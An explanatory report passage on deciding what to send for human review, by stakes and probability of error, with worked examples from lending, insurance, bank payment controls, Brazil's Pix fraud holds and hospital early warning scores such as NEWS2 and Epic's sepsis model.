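The under-triage rate is 20% if we divide the ten missed patients by the 50 urgent ones, but 1% if we divide by all 1,000. The over-triage rate is 12% if we divide the over-triaged patients by all those who were not urgent, but 73% if we divide by those the nurse rated as urgent. All four figures describe the same nurse, so comparing a nurse with a computer model is meaningful only if both rates use the same denominator.

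Although under-triage seems much worse than over-triage, over-triage also harms urgent patients by filling the queue ahead of them. Suppose a more cautious nurse identifies 45 of the 50 urgent patients but also rates 310 others as urgent. If the doctors can see only 150 patients promptly and take them in order of arrival, they reach about 19 of the urgent patients in time, compared with 40 before.

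Urgency also changes while patients wait. Gocmen and colleagues cite a hospital model in which patients move at random between a moderate and an urgent state, so a rating made on arrival can soon be out of date. Hospitals deal with this on their wards by repeatedly reassessing patients with early warning scores.

These forecasts are hard to check afterwards because successful intervention prevents the harm they predict. If a doctor sees a patient at once and the patient recovers, the records may show no sign of the danger. A model trained on such records could learn that the most urgent patients are safe to leave waiting. Platforms have the same problem, since a post stops collecting views when a reviewer removes it. Haimovich and colleagues trained and tested on posts that had stayed up, including 100,000 that reviewers had cleared. A platform would have to leave some violating posts online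 to learn how they spread, and a hospital could hardly make urgent patients wait to improve its data.

### Forecasting the size of a loss

Lenders commonly calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the lender wouldn't recover. Suppose a model approves a loan with a 5% chance of default. If the borrower defaulted, they would owe 15,000 euros and the bank would lose 60% of that. The stakes of a wrong approval are 9,000 euros, and the expected loss is 450 euros.

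The 5% is the error probability here, so the stakes must not include it too. If a bank used the expected loss of 450 euros as the stakes and multiplied it by 5% again, it would get 22.50 euros. If a review cost 50 euros, the bank would then leave the loan to the model, even though a review by a reliable reviewer would be worthwhile.

A lender may have to forecast how much a borrower will owe at default. A customer with a credit limit of 10,000 euros may owe 2,000 today and 9,000 by the time of default, because people who run short of money tend to borrow more. Today's balance is easy to check, but using it would understate the stakes by a factor of 4.5.

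Insurers face a similar problem with claims that develop slowly. Suppose 95% of claims for a strained back end up costing 2,000 euros, while 5% lead to surgery and cost 100,000. The average cost is then 6,900 euros. The expected-loss rule has to use this average, because the typical cost of 2,000 euros leaves out the rare expensive claims.

Researchers often train forecasting models to predict the logarithm of an outcome's size rather than the size itself, because a few huge values can otherwise dominate the training. Sahu and colleagues did this for online discussions. For the back claims, the best prediction on the log scale corresponds to about 2,400 euros, roughly a third of the true average. An insurer using that figure would rank a back claim below a damaged roof that will certainly cost 5,000 euros, even though the back claim has the higher expected cost. The ranking would still be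 right if every kind of claim had the same relative spread, because all the forecasts would be too low by the same factor. In practice, the kinds of claim with the widest spread drop furthest down the queue, and these are the claims that occasionally become very expensive.

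## How do banks use payment amounts to decide what a person must check?

In the simplest approach, a bank uses the amount of a payment to set how many people must approve it before the money is sent.

### Dual control and approval tiers

Under dual control, one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before the bank sends it. Approval tiers limit how large a payment each person may release. A bank might let one employee release payments of up to 10,000 euros, require a colleague's approval above that, and also require a manager's approval above 1 million euros. If software prepared the payment, asking a person to approve it is a form of escalation.

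Supervisors in the United States check for these controls. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, has a checklist for examiners, *Wire Transfers* (2024), that covers who may initiate and approve a transfer, how the bank separates those duties, and what approval limits its staff have. Older examination procedures, *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures*, include a check for dual control. Another FDIC checklist extends the limits to business customers, whose authorization lists cap how much each employee may transfer. It also covers payments that draw on money the bank has not yet collected. If such a payment would exceed an established limit, staff should refer it to someone with authority to approve it.

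Dual control, which requires a second person to approve a payment, also protects the bank from its own staff. Letting routine payments, such as a supplier's monthly invoice, skip the second approval could save time, but it would weaken that protection. An employee who enters payments all day knows what a routine one looks like and can make a theft resemble it, as can an outsider who has stolen the employee's password. The amount is harder to disguise, since a thief who sends less also steals less. The thief can split a large payment into several small ones, but the bank can prevent this by limiting the daily total as well.

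The bank also rarely has enough very large payments with known outcomes to prove that its model can be trusted with them, as in the 20,000-euro example. But approvers who check every very large payment almost never see an error. If a bank sends 200 payments above a million euros each working day and one a year is wrong, its approvers review about 50,000 payments for every error.

### Limits that depend on the fraud rate

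An amount limit can also take probability into account. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The EU's technical standards, which have applied since September 2019, let a payment provider skip this step for some online payments if its own analysis finds the payment low-risk and the amount does not exceed a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the fraudulent share, by value, of its payments of that type.

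The table shows the highest fraud rate allowed at each ceiling, and the ceiling multiplied by that rate.

| Ceiling | Card payments: highest fraud rate | Ceiling × rate | Credit transfers: highest fraud rate | Ceiling × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

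Each product is the expected loss on a payment at the ceiling, assuming the payment is as risky as the provider's average. If the standards capped expected loss, all the products for one type of payment would be equal. They are nearly equal for cards at the two lower ceilings and for transfers at the two higher ones. But a card provider that wants to move from 250 to 500 euros has to cut its fraud rate to a sixth, when halving it would keep the expected loss the same. The fraud threshold derived earlier would justify a limit of 15 cents if authentication stopped every fraud and cost 15 cents in customers' time and abandoned purchases, but the standards are stricter than that at 500 euros.

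The fraud rate covers the provider's whole business, so it gives little information about a particular payment. The standards therefore also require an analysis of each payment.

The customer must authenticate any payment that fails these tests. No employee reviews it, so the rule can cover millions of payments without creating a queue. The rule gives little protection when a fraudster has talked the customer into paying, because the customer will authenticate the payment willingly. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace the directive behind these standards, and new technical standards on authentication are to follow.

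Brazil has a simpler rule of the same kind. According to A Gazeta do Acre's *BC faz ajustes nas regras do Pix* (2024), the central bank decided to limit payments through Pix, the country's instant payment system, to 200 reais each and 1,000 reais a day when customers use a phone or computer not registered with their bank. Fraud is more likely on an unfamiliar device. If it is ten times as likely, a limit ten times lower keeps the expected loss on the largest allowed payment the same.

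### A limit on what can be lost at night

Pix payments settle within seconds, and the sender's bank cannot reverse them. Brazilians made about 5.9 billion of them a month in 2025, according to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a study that simulates Pix fraud.

Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142* (2021) limits payments between individuals to 1,000 reais per account from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The limit applies to the total sent through one payment system, so splitting a payment doesn't get around it. Customers may ask for a different limit, but an increase requested online takes at least 24 hours to take effect. They can also register trusted accounts to receive larger amounts, again with a 24-hour wait if they do it online.

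The limit was partly a response to kidnappers who force people to empty their accounts. João Manoel Pinho de Mello, a director of the central bank, argued that the crime becomes less attractive if it yields only 1,000 reais, according to *O Pix e outros meios de pagamento digitais* (2021). He also said that 90% of Pix payments in those hours were for 500 reais or less, so most customers would hardly notice the limit. The argument depends on the 24-hour wait, because without it a kidnapper could make the victim raise the limit immediately.

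The night limit reduces the amount at risk without sending any payment to a person for review. It works even when a fraud model would detect nothing unusual because the victim is using their own phone and password. It also inconveniences people who have an honest reason to send 5,000 reais at midnight and didn't arrange it the day before.

### Half an hour to decide

For payments within the limits, a Brazilian bank that suspects fraud can hold the money while someone investigates. Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* normally allows 40 seconds for a whole payment, but it gives the sender's bank more time to authorize one it suspects is fraudulent. The bank may take up to 30 minutes if the payment was ordered between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on a business day, and up to 60 minutes at other times. According to Zeimarani and colleagues, the payment settles if the hold expires without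 a decision. A bank with too few analysts therefore releases payments it has already marked as suspicious.

The bank must also tell the customer about the delay and offer to cancel the payment. Banco Central do Brasil's *Requisitos mínimos para a experiência do usuário* (2025) gives an example message that says the bank needs 30 more minutes and asks whether the customer wants to cancel. Asking the customer takes little extra work and adds a second reviewer who may know things the analyst doesn't. It probably helps most when the customer has begun to doubt the person they are paying. If a thief has taken over the phone, the message may reach only the thief.

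UK banks have much longer to check a suspicious payment. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. As in Brazil, suspicion triggers the hold, whatever the amount. An analyst with several days can call the customer more than once or contact the receiving bank, but a genuine house purchase can fall through in that time.

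The short Brazilian hold matters because the money is hard to recover later. Victims can ask for it back through a return mechanism, but Banco Central do Brasil's *FAQ Participantes do Pix* stresses that this isn't a chargeback like those card networks offer. The receiving bank can refuse a return if the account is empty. Zeimarani and colleagues calculate from the central bank's data that in 2025 the mechanism returned 9% of the value in the claims that banks accepted. More than half of the value was lost because the receiving accounts were empty.

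Even before anyone complains, the receiving bank may also block suspicious money for up to 72 hours, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. But criminals move the money on quickly. Zeimarani and colleagues recount a case from the central bank's training material in which five victims' payments went to four "mule" accounts, whose holders pass on stolen money. The mules forwarded it within two to four minutes, and 863,000 reais went through four rounds of transfers in under five hours.

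### What happens when there are too few analysts

PixSim simulates about 1.08 million accounts to test how banks should use the hold. The simulation includes ordinary payments, four kinds of fraud, and networks of money mules. A model gives every payment a fraud score, and a rule then determines whether the payment goes through, is held for an analyst, or is blocked. If no analyst reviews a held payment before the hold expires, it goes through.

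Zeimarani and colleagues compared several rules, both for a team of six analysts and for a team of three. The table shows the share of the victims' money that was lost for good.

| Rule | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Hold payments above a fixed score, up to an hourly maximum | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| The same, but block the highest scores without review | 12.1% | 32.0% |
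| Hold fewer payments as the queue grows | 22.1% | 31.4% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule, which blocks the payments with the highest scores, did best because it stopped the most suspicious payments without using any of the analysts' time. With three analysts, it did no better than the queue-based rule. It kept raising alerts that nobody could answer, and 77% of its alerts expired, compared with 12% under the queue-based rule. With four analysts, a first set of runs suggested that the queue-based rule was better, but ten more runs didn't confirm this. The fixed rule's lead therefore depends on staffing, but the experiment doesn't show that it ever falls clearly behind.

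A single bank might see a larger difference. The simulation applies each rule at every bank in the country, so the fixed rule's total also includes transfers between mules that were stopped after the money had left the victim's account. Before the money left that account, the fixed rule stopped 56.5% of it with six analysts, and the queue-based rule stopped 51.6%. With three analysts, the fixed rule stopped 24.4% and the queue-based rule 40.2%. These figures are closer to a single bank's situation because a bank can control only its own customers' payments, although its queue would also differ from a national one.

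The analysts' schedule also mattered. Spreading the six analysts' hours evenly over the day, instead of matching them to the number of alerts, raised the share of expired alerts under the fixed rule from 2% to 52%. More fraud had a similar effect to fewer staff. When the researchers multiplied the amount of fraud by five and kept the six analysts, victims lost between 37% and 59% of their money under every rule that checked payments.

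Blocking without review also depends heavily on a good model. In the worst version tested, the model gave the maximum score to so many payments that the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days. By the study's measure of the harm from a wrongful block, these blocks did far more harm than letting every fraud through would have done.

These results all depend on assumptions about the reviewers, because the researchers had no data on how well analysts recognise fraud. They assumed that an analyst stops 85% of payments by thieves who have taken over an account, but only 55% of those that a scammer has persuaded the customer to make. They also assumed that an analyst wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate payments and typically needs six minutes per case. They expect actual losses to be higher than the simulated ones, partly because real mules may be harder to detect.

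PixSim therefore tests how to use scarce reviewers, but not escalation by stakes. Its alerts depend on the fraud score. A large amount can raise that score because frauds tend to be larger than a customer's usual payments. But PixSim handles a payment of 100 reais and one of 10,000 the same way if they have the same score, and the analysts take alerts in order of arrival.

This ignores how much more a review of the large payment is worth under the study's assumptions. Suppose each of those two payments has a 6% chance of being a scam, which is about the share of alerts that turned out to be a victim's payment in the main version. The study counts a wrongful refusal as 50 reais of harm plus 2% of the amount. Before subtracting the analyst's pay, reviewing the small payment is worth about 2 reais and reviewing the large one about 323. If the analyst can review only one before its hold expires,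 it should be the large one, even if it arrived later. Nobody has yet shown how much money this would save on Pix, because the simulation didn't include a queue ordered by expected loss.

### Large errors that people approved

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders. By mistake, it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, repaying a loan that wasn't due until 2023.

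Three people handled the payment, one more than dual control requires. One entered it, a colleague checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. According to the federal court in New York that heard the dispute, all three believed that changing one software setting would keep the principal in an internal account, but they needed to change three settings. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars, and an appeals court did not rule in Citibank's favour until 2022.

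Adding approvers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three people overlooks an error 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three overlook it in one case in a thousand. But if they all misunderstand the software in the same way, the second and third catch almost nothing the first missed. A screen showing that $900 million was about to be sent when only $8 million was due would probably have helped more than a fourth approver.

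In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell shares worth 58 million dollars and mistakenly created an order for 444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that the firm's automatic limits blocked about 255 billion of it, but no limit rejected the whole order. The remaining 189 billion reached a trading algorithm, which sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 lines of warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. No one else reviewed those warnings before the order went out. UK regulators fined the firm nearly 62 million pounds.

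In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following year. The employee who entered the payment and a second employee who had to check it both missed the error. A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after the payment took effect, and the bank reversed the payment within hours. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

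A limit that automatically rejects payments, rather than sending them for review, could have stopped this last error. The sum was more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets, so no legitimate payment could have been that large. Rejecting impossible amounts requires no estimate of probability and no reviewer's time. Such a limit wouldn't have helped with the Revlon payment, since a bank of that size sometimes has good reason to send 900 million dollars. The amount of the Revlon payment was a reason for review, but the approvers also needed to see how it compared with what the bank owed.

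These cases became public because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often dual control catches an error. A bank has no reason to announce a payment that an approver stopped.

### Small payments that test a stolen card

An amount limit works badly when criminals use a small payment to prepare for a large one. Someone who buys stolen card numbers doesn't know which still work, so they may first test each one with a cheap purchase. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) warns that a model may overlook these tests if it measures the cost of a missed fraud by the transaction amount.

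Suppose a thief tests a card with a 1-euro purchase, and the card has 3,000 euros of credit left. If the model gives the purchase a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss on the purchase is 2 cents, so it isn't worth paying an analyst 5 euros to review it. If the bank counts the whole 3,000 euros as the stakes, the expected loss is 60 euros and the review is worthwhile.

Several studies that Wickramanayake and colleagues survey measure the stakes by the credit still available on the card. Mahmoudi and Duman, for example, compared five ways of turning available credit into a weight for training a model. Weighting each card by its available credit divided by the average did best at catching fraud with few false alarms. A steeper formula, which adds one to that ratio and squares the result, saved the most money on the transactions the model ranked highest. A bank that wants to use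 its analysts' time well would therefore have reason to prefer the steeper formula, though the bank would then miss more frauds on cards with little credit.

Available credit can also exaggerate the stakes. If the thief next tries to spend 2,000 euros, the bank will have another chance to stop the theft, and may find that purchase much more suspicious than the first. Suppose the bank would stop the later purchases 70% of the time. Missing the 1-euro test purchase then costs about 900 euros on average instead of 3,000, and its expected loss falls to 18 euros. That still justifies a 5-euro review, but a bank that used the full 3,000 would put the purchase ahead of others with higher expected losses.

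A bank cannot review every small purchase, so it needs some sign that a purchase is a test of a stolen card. A single 1-euro purchase looks ordinary, but two hundred cards each charged 1 euro at the same shop within ten minutes suggest testing. An analyst who reviewed those purchases as a single case could block all two hundred cards. The purchases total 200 euros, but if each card has 3,000 euros of credit, up to 600,000 euros is at stake.

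## What happens when hospitals escalate by how ill a patient appears?

Hospital wards have no direct measure of what is at stake for a patient, so nurses check pulse, breathing and other vital signs at intervals for signs of danger. An early warning score combines these readings into one number, which determines who must see the patient under the hospital's rules. According to *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, such tools are based on the premise that abnormal vital signs accompany 59% of cases in which a patient gets worse. A score that uses only vital signs will struggle to detect the other cases.

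### How NEWS2 turns readings into a response

NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains how it works. Staff take six measurements and give each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the normal range. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The table shows the scores for an invented patient two days after an operation.

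| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 105 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert, not confused | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

None of these readings is alarming on its own, but together they require an urgent assessment. If the patient later needs oxygen through a mask to stay at 95%, the total rises to 8 and the case becomes an emergency. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what must happen at each level.

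| Score | Minimum frequency of readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 points for any one measurement | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness |
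| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit |

Under older systems, staff often called a team when a single reading passed a fixed limit. This approach can miss very sick patients, because someone can reach a total NEWS of 12 without scoring the maximum of 3 on any measurement. It also raises many needless alerts. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which NEWS distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients well, while 44 sets of single-reading rules triggered alerts often. The College now treats one extreme reading as less urgent than a total score of 5.

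### What the score measures

A doctor comes to the bedside when a patient's score is high, even if the nurse has checked the pulse twice and is certain that it is 105. The ward's default decision is to leave the patient on routine observation, and a score of 6 means that this decision is more likely than usual to be wrong. For almost every patient on the ward, a wrong decision could lead to death or lasting injury, so ranking patients by how likely the decision is to be wrong is roughly the same as ranking them by expected loss.

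Doubt affects the score only when staff can't tell whether a patient's confusion is new. The College tells them to assume that it is, which adds 3 points, enough for an urgent review.

The danger to a patient can differ from the harm a doctor could prevent. Someone near the end of life may score 10 when no treatment would help. The clinical team can decide to stop routine scoring in such cases, after discussing it with the patient or family.

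The original NEWS also caused problems for some people with chronic lung disease. Too much oxygen can make carbon dioxide build up dangerously in their blood, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92%. A patient at 90% on extra oxygen scored 5 despite being within that range. Giving more oxygen could lower the score but risked harming the patient, and users warned the College that the score might encourage it. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for these patients, on which a saturation of 90% scores 0 and only the 2 points for extra oxygen remain.

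### How alert burden arises

Suppose 1% of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. A score has 70% sensitivity, meaning it flags 70% of those patients, and 90% specificity, meaning it flags only 10% of the others. It then flags 7 of the 10 patients who will deteriorate and 99 of the 990 who won't. Staff must answer 106 alerts, about 15 for each true one. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 6.6%.

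Most of this burden arises because few patients deteriorate. If 4% of the patients were going to deteriorate, the same score would produce 124 alerts, 28 of them true, or between four and five alerts for each true one. A hospital that moves a score from a high-risk unit to all its wards should therefore expect a larger share of false alerts, even if the score works as well as before.

Designers can make a model miss fewer patients if they accept more false alerts. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, describes two models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), one that misses fewer patients and one that raises fewer false alerts. The table applies their published accuracy to the same 1,000 patients, although the original studies covered different populations.

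| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Patients missed | Alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | 70% | 90% | 7 | 99 | 3 | 15 |
| Giannini and colleagues' model | 26% | 98% | 2.6 | 20 | 7.4 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 90% | 64% | 9 | 356 | 1 | 41 |

These figures are based on one score per patient. On a real ward, a patient whose NEWS2 stays at 5 needs new readings at least every hour, so one illness can set off 24 alerts in a day. Published rates are hard to compare because some studies count alerts, while others count patients or hospital stays.

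Real scores have produced similar alert burdens. Edelson and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays, setting each to catch as many deteriorating patients as a NEWS of 5 would. The positive predictive value ranged from 6.3% for the Deterioration Index, made by the records company Epic, to 17.3% for a machine-learning score called eCART. Epic's index therefore raised about sixteen alerts for each true one, and eCART about six. NEWS2, which a nurse can add up by hand, was better than Epic's index at identifying which patients would deteriorate. The lead researcher has a financial interest in eCART, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

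*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* examined scores from one UK acute hospital. Among patients whom staff would try to resuscitate, deterioration was rare, alerts were frequent and sensitivity was low. The study concludes that answering every alert at the current thresholds would take enough staff time to compete with the other ways patients get a doctor's attention. When NHS England extended NEWS2 to all adults in acute hospitals in 2019, there was little evidence on how many staff the responses would need.

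### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind involved a different Epic product, a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals had it before outsiders published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of the stays. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

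Doctors already knew about many of the patients with sepsis whom the alerts identified. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis set off an alert and had not already received timely antibiotics. Even a correct alert may be worth nothing if the doctor is already treating the patient, because it takes time to read and prevents little harm.

A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests why the model could look much better in other tests. They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The figure was 87% when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently relying on signs that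 doctors already suspected an infection.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training may fix errors caused by differences between hospitals, but the model can still learn from doctors' orders. Hospitals should therefore test it on predictions made before treatment began.

### Does answering the alerts help patients?

Fifteen alerts for each true one could still be worthwhile. If each assessment takes ten minutes, clinicians spend two and a half hours per true alert. If one true alert in ten leads to treatment that saves a life, the hospital spends 25 hours per life saved, which almost anyone would accept. If those patients would have been treated anyway, the hospital spends the same time and gains nothing. Accuracy figures would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing patients' outcomes.

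In MERIT, the first large trial, Hillman and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to continue as before. Staff could call the team when a vital sign passed a set limit or when they were seriously worried. Over six months, hospitals with a team had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with a team and 5.9 in those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

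MERIT is weak evidence against a prompt response, because patients often didn't get one. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%.

Automatic alerts remove the need for someone to decide to call. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system in a UK hospital that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared two periods on the same wards, so other changes in care or in the patients could account for some of the fall. Doctors' recorded decisions not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 99 to 135, so an alert can lead to a decision about which treatments a patient should have as well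 as to a rescue.

### Nurses who read the alerts first

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a system that the health organisation Kaiser Permanente introduced in stages at 19 Californian hospitals. A model calculated each patient's risk of deterioration from the electronic record. When the risk passed a threshold, the alert went to a nurse working remotely rather than to the ward staff. The nurse reviewed the record and contacted the hospital's rapid response team if the patient needed attention.

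Of 548,838 hospital stays outside intensive care, 43,949 (8%) reached the alert threshold. Escobar and colleagues compared the 15,487 at hospitals that already used the system with the 28,462 at hospitals that did not yet use it. Kaiser Permanente (2020) published the unadjusted results.

| | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
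| Average hospital stay | 6.7 days | 7.5 days |

The risk of death was 23% lower with the system, or 16% lower after Escobar and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients. Other differences may remain because the study did not assign patients or hospitals at random. Hospitals without the system also contributed more of the earlier patients, so if hospitals were improving anyway, the system would look more effective than it was.

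The study also doesn't show how much the remote nurses contributed, because no hospital sent the alerts directly to the wards instead of using the nurses. Kaiser Permanente credits the results partly to reorganising work around the alerts and to close cooperation between doctors and nurses.

### Turning nurses' worry into a score

The CONCERN system estimates a patient's risk from nurses' behaviour. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and at unusual times, and to write more comments in the record. Other staff rarely see those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score from the pattern of checks and comments and shows it to the whole team.

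CONCERN's developers tested it in a year-long trial that randomly assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to the system or to usual care. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports results for more than 60,000 patients. With CONCERN, the risk of death was over 35% lower and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, while patients were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. If the score prompts staff to move patients in time, we would expect more transfers and fewer deaths.

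Columbia also announced that hospital stays were more than half a day shorter, but the researchers later published a correction. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected reduction as about 4%, or six hours in a six-day stay. The correction doesn't undermine the finding on deaths, but a one-third fall in deaths is a very large effect for a score on a screen, and another team should repeat the trial before hospitals rely on the result. The trial also mixed ordinary wards with intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely.

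### What the newer trials add up to

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials, including MERIT and CONCERN. Their main comparison included only trials of reasonably similar electronic systems on ordinary wards, six for each outcome, with about 13,500 observations. The table gives odds ratios compared with usual care, so a value below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers. The range in brackets gives the plausible values.

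| System | Deaths | Unplanned transfers to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from fixed rules or scores | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Alerts from predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every range includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm because the trials were too small. Yin and colleagues calculate that researchers would need 8,262 participants to detect a 20% reduction in deaths with continuous monitoring, but the trials had 927. Pooling MERIT with two other trials of response teams gave an odds ratio of 0.94 for cardiac arrest, with a range from 0.77 to 1.14.

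The strict selection also kept the largest favourable results, from CONCERN and SCREEN, out of the main comparison. SCREEN, a trial of electronic sepsis alerts among about 60,000 ward patients in Saudi Arabia, was excluded because it counted hospital deaths over 90 days. Patients on wards with the alerts had a 15% lower risk of death. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN, the estimate for rule-based alerts became 0.86, with a range from 0.53 to 1.41. The range stayed wide because their method allows for different systems having different effects. A hospital planning to copy SCREEN exactly has better evidence than one choosing "rule-based alerts" in general.

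Trials of alerts can go wrong in ways that drug trials seldom do. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display of each patient's predicted risk that was on at some beds and off at others. Yin and colleagues found that clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to the beds with the display. This was sensible care, but it made the patients in the two groups less alike.

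Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes a study of the introduction of Epic's Deterioration Index across several New Jersey hospitals, with 23,132 patients. The software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts the response team when a patient enters the highest category, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The study linked the system to fewer deaths, but as with Subbe's study, other changes made at the same time may partly explain the link. The same index did worse than NEWS2 in Edelson's comparison, so even a mediocre score may do some good if it reliably brings a capable team to the bedside.

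*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a larger test at several South Korean hospitals, which will start using the alerts at different, randomly chosen times. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce the number of alerts is to call a doctor only at a higher score, but a threshold set too high would miss the chance to treat people early. When the Royal College of Physicians set the thresholds, it weighed this risk against the risk that too many alerts would overwhelm hospitals and lose the staff's trust.

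Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, propose setting the alarm threshold by how many alarms staff can handle. Several of them work for a company that develops such software. Their approach resembles the capacity price, since an alert is worth answering only if the clinician has no better use for the time. It also means a patient with a given score may see a doctor in a well-staffed hospital but not in a short-staffed one.

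A higher threshold misses patients in the early stages of an illness, who may have the most to gain from treatment. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues argue instead for simple signs and a low threshold for calling help, in a hospital where staff feel responsible for responding. That could work if the response team has time to spare, but if it doesn't, the extra calls delay it in reaching the sickest patients.

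### Adding a first reader

Having someone screen alerts before they reach the response team can remove false ones without raising the threshold. Suppose a nurse reviews the 106 alerts in the earlier example and correctly dismisses 80% of the false ones but mistakenly dismisses 10% of the true ones. The response team then receives about 26 alerts, of which 6.3 are true, so it makes about four visits for each true alert instead of 15. At five minutes a record, the review takes the nurse almost nine hours. A nurse who dismisses alerts all day may also begin to overlook true ones, as people tend to when targets are rare.

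Hospitals disagree about who may dismiss an alert. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes hospitals that let senior ward nurses dismiss an alert from a high score, for instance when the patient already has a treatment plan. The Royal College of Physicians is more cautious and tells clinicians who think the score is too high for the patient's condition to refer the decision to someone more senior. This protects patients from a nurse's mistake, but senior staff still have to handle false alerts that the filter was meant to keep from them.

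A nurse working remotely also sees only what somebody has entered in the record, and so will miss grey skin or strange speech unless a colleague at the bedside has written it down.

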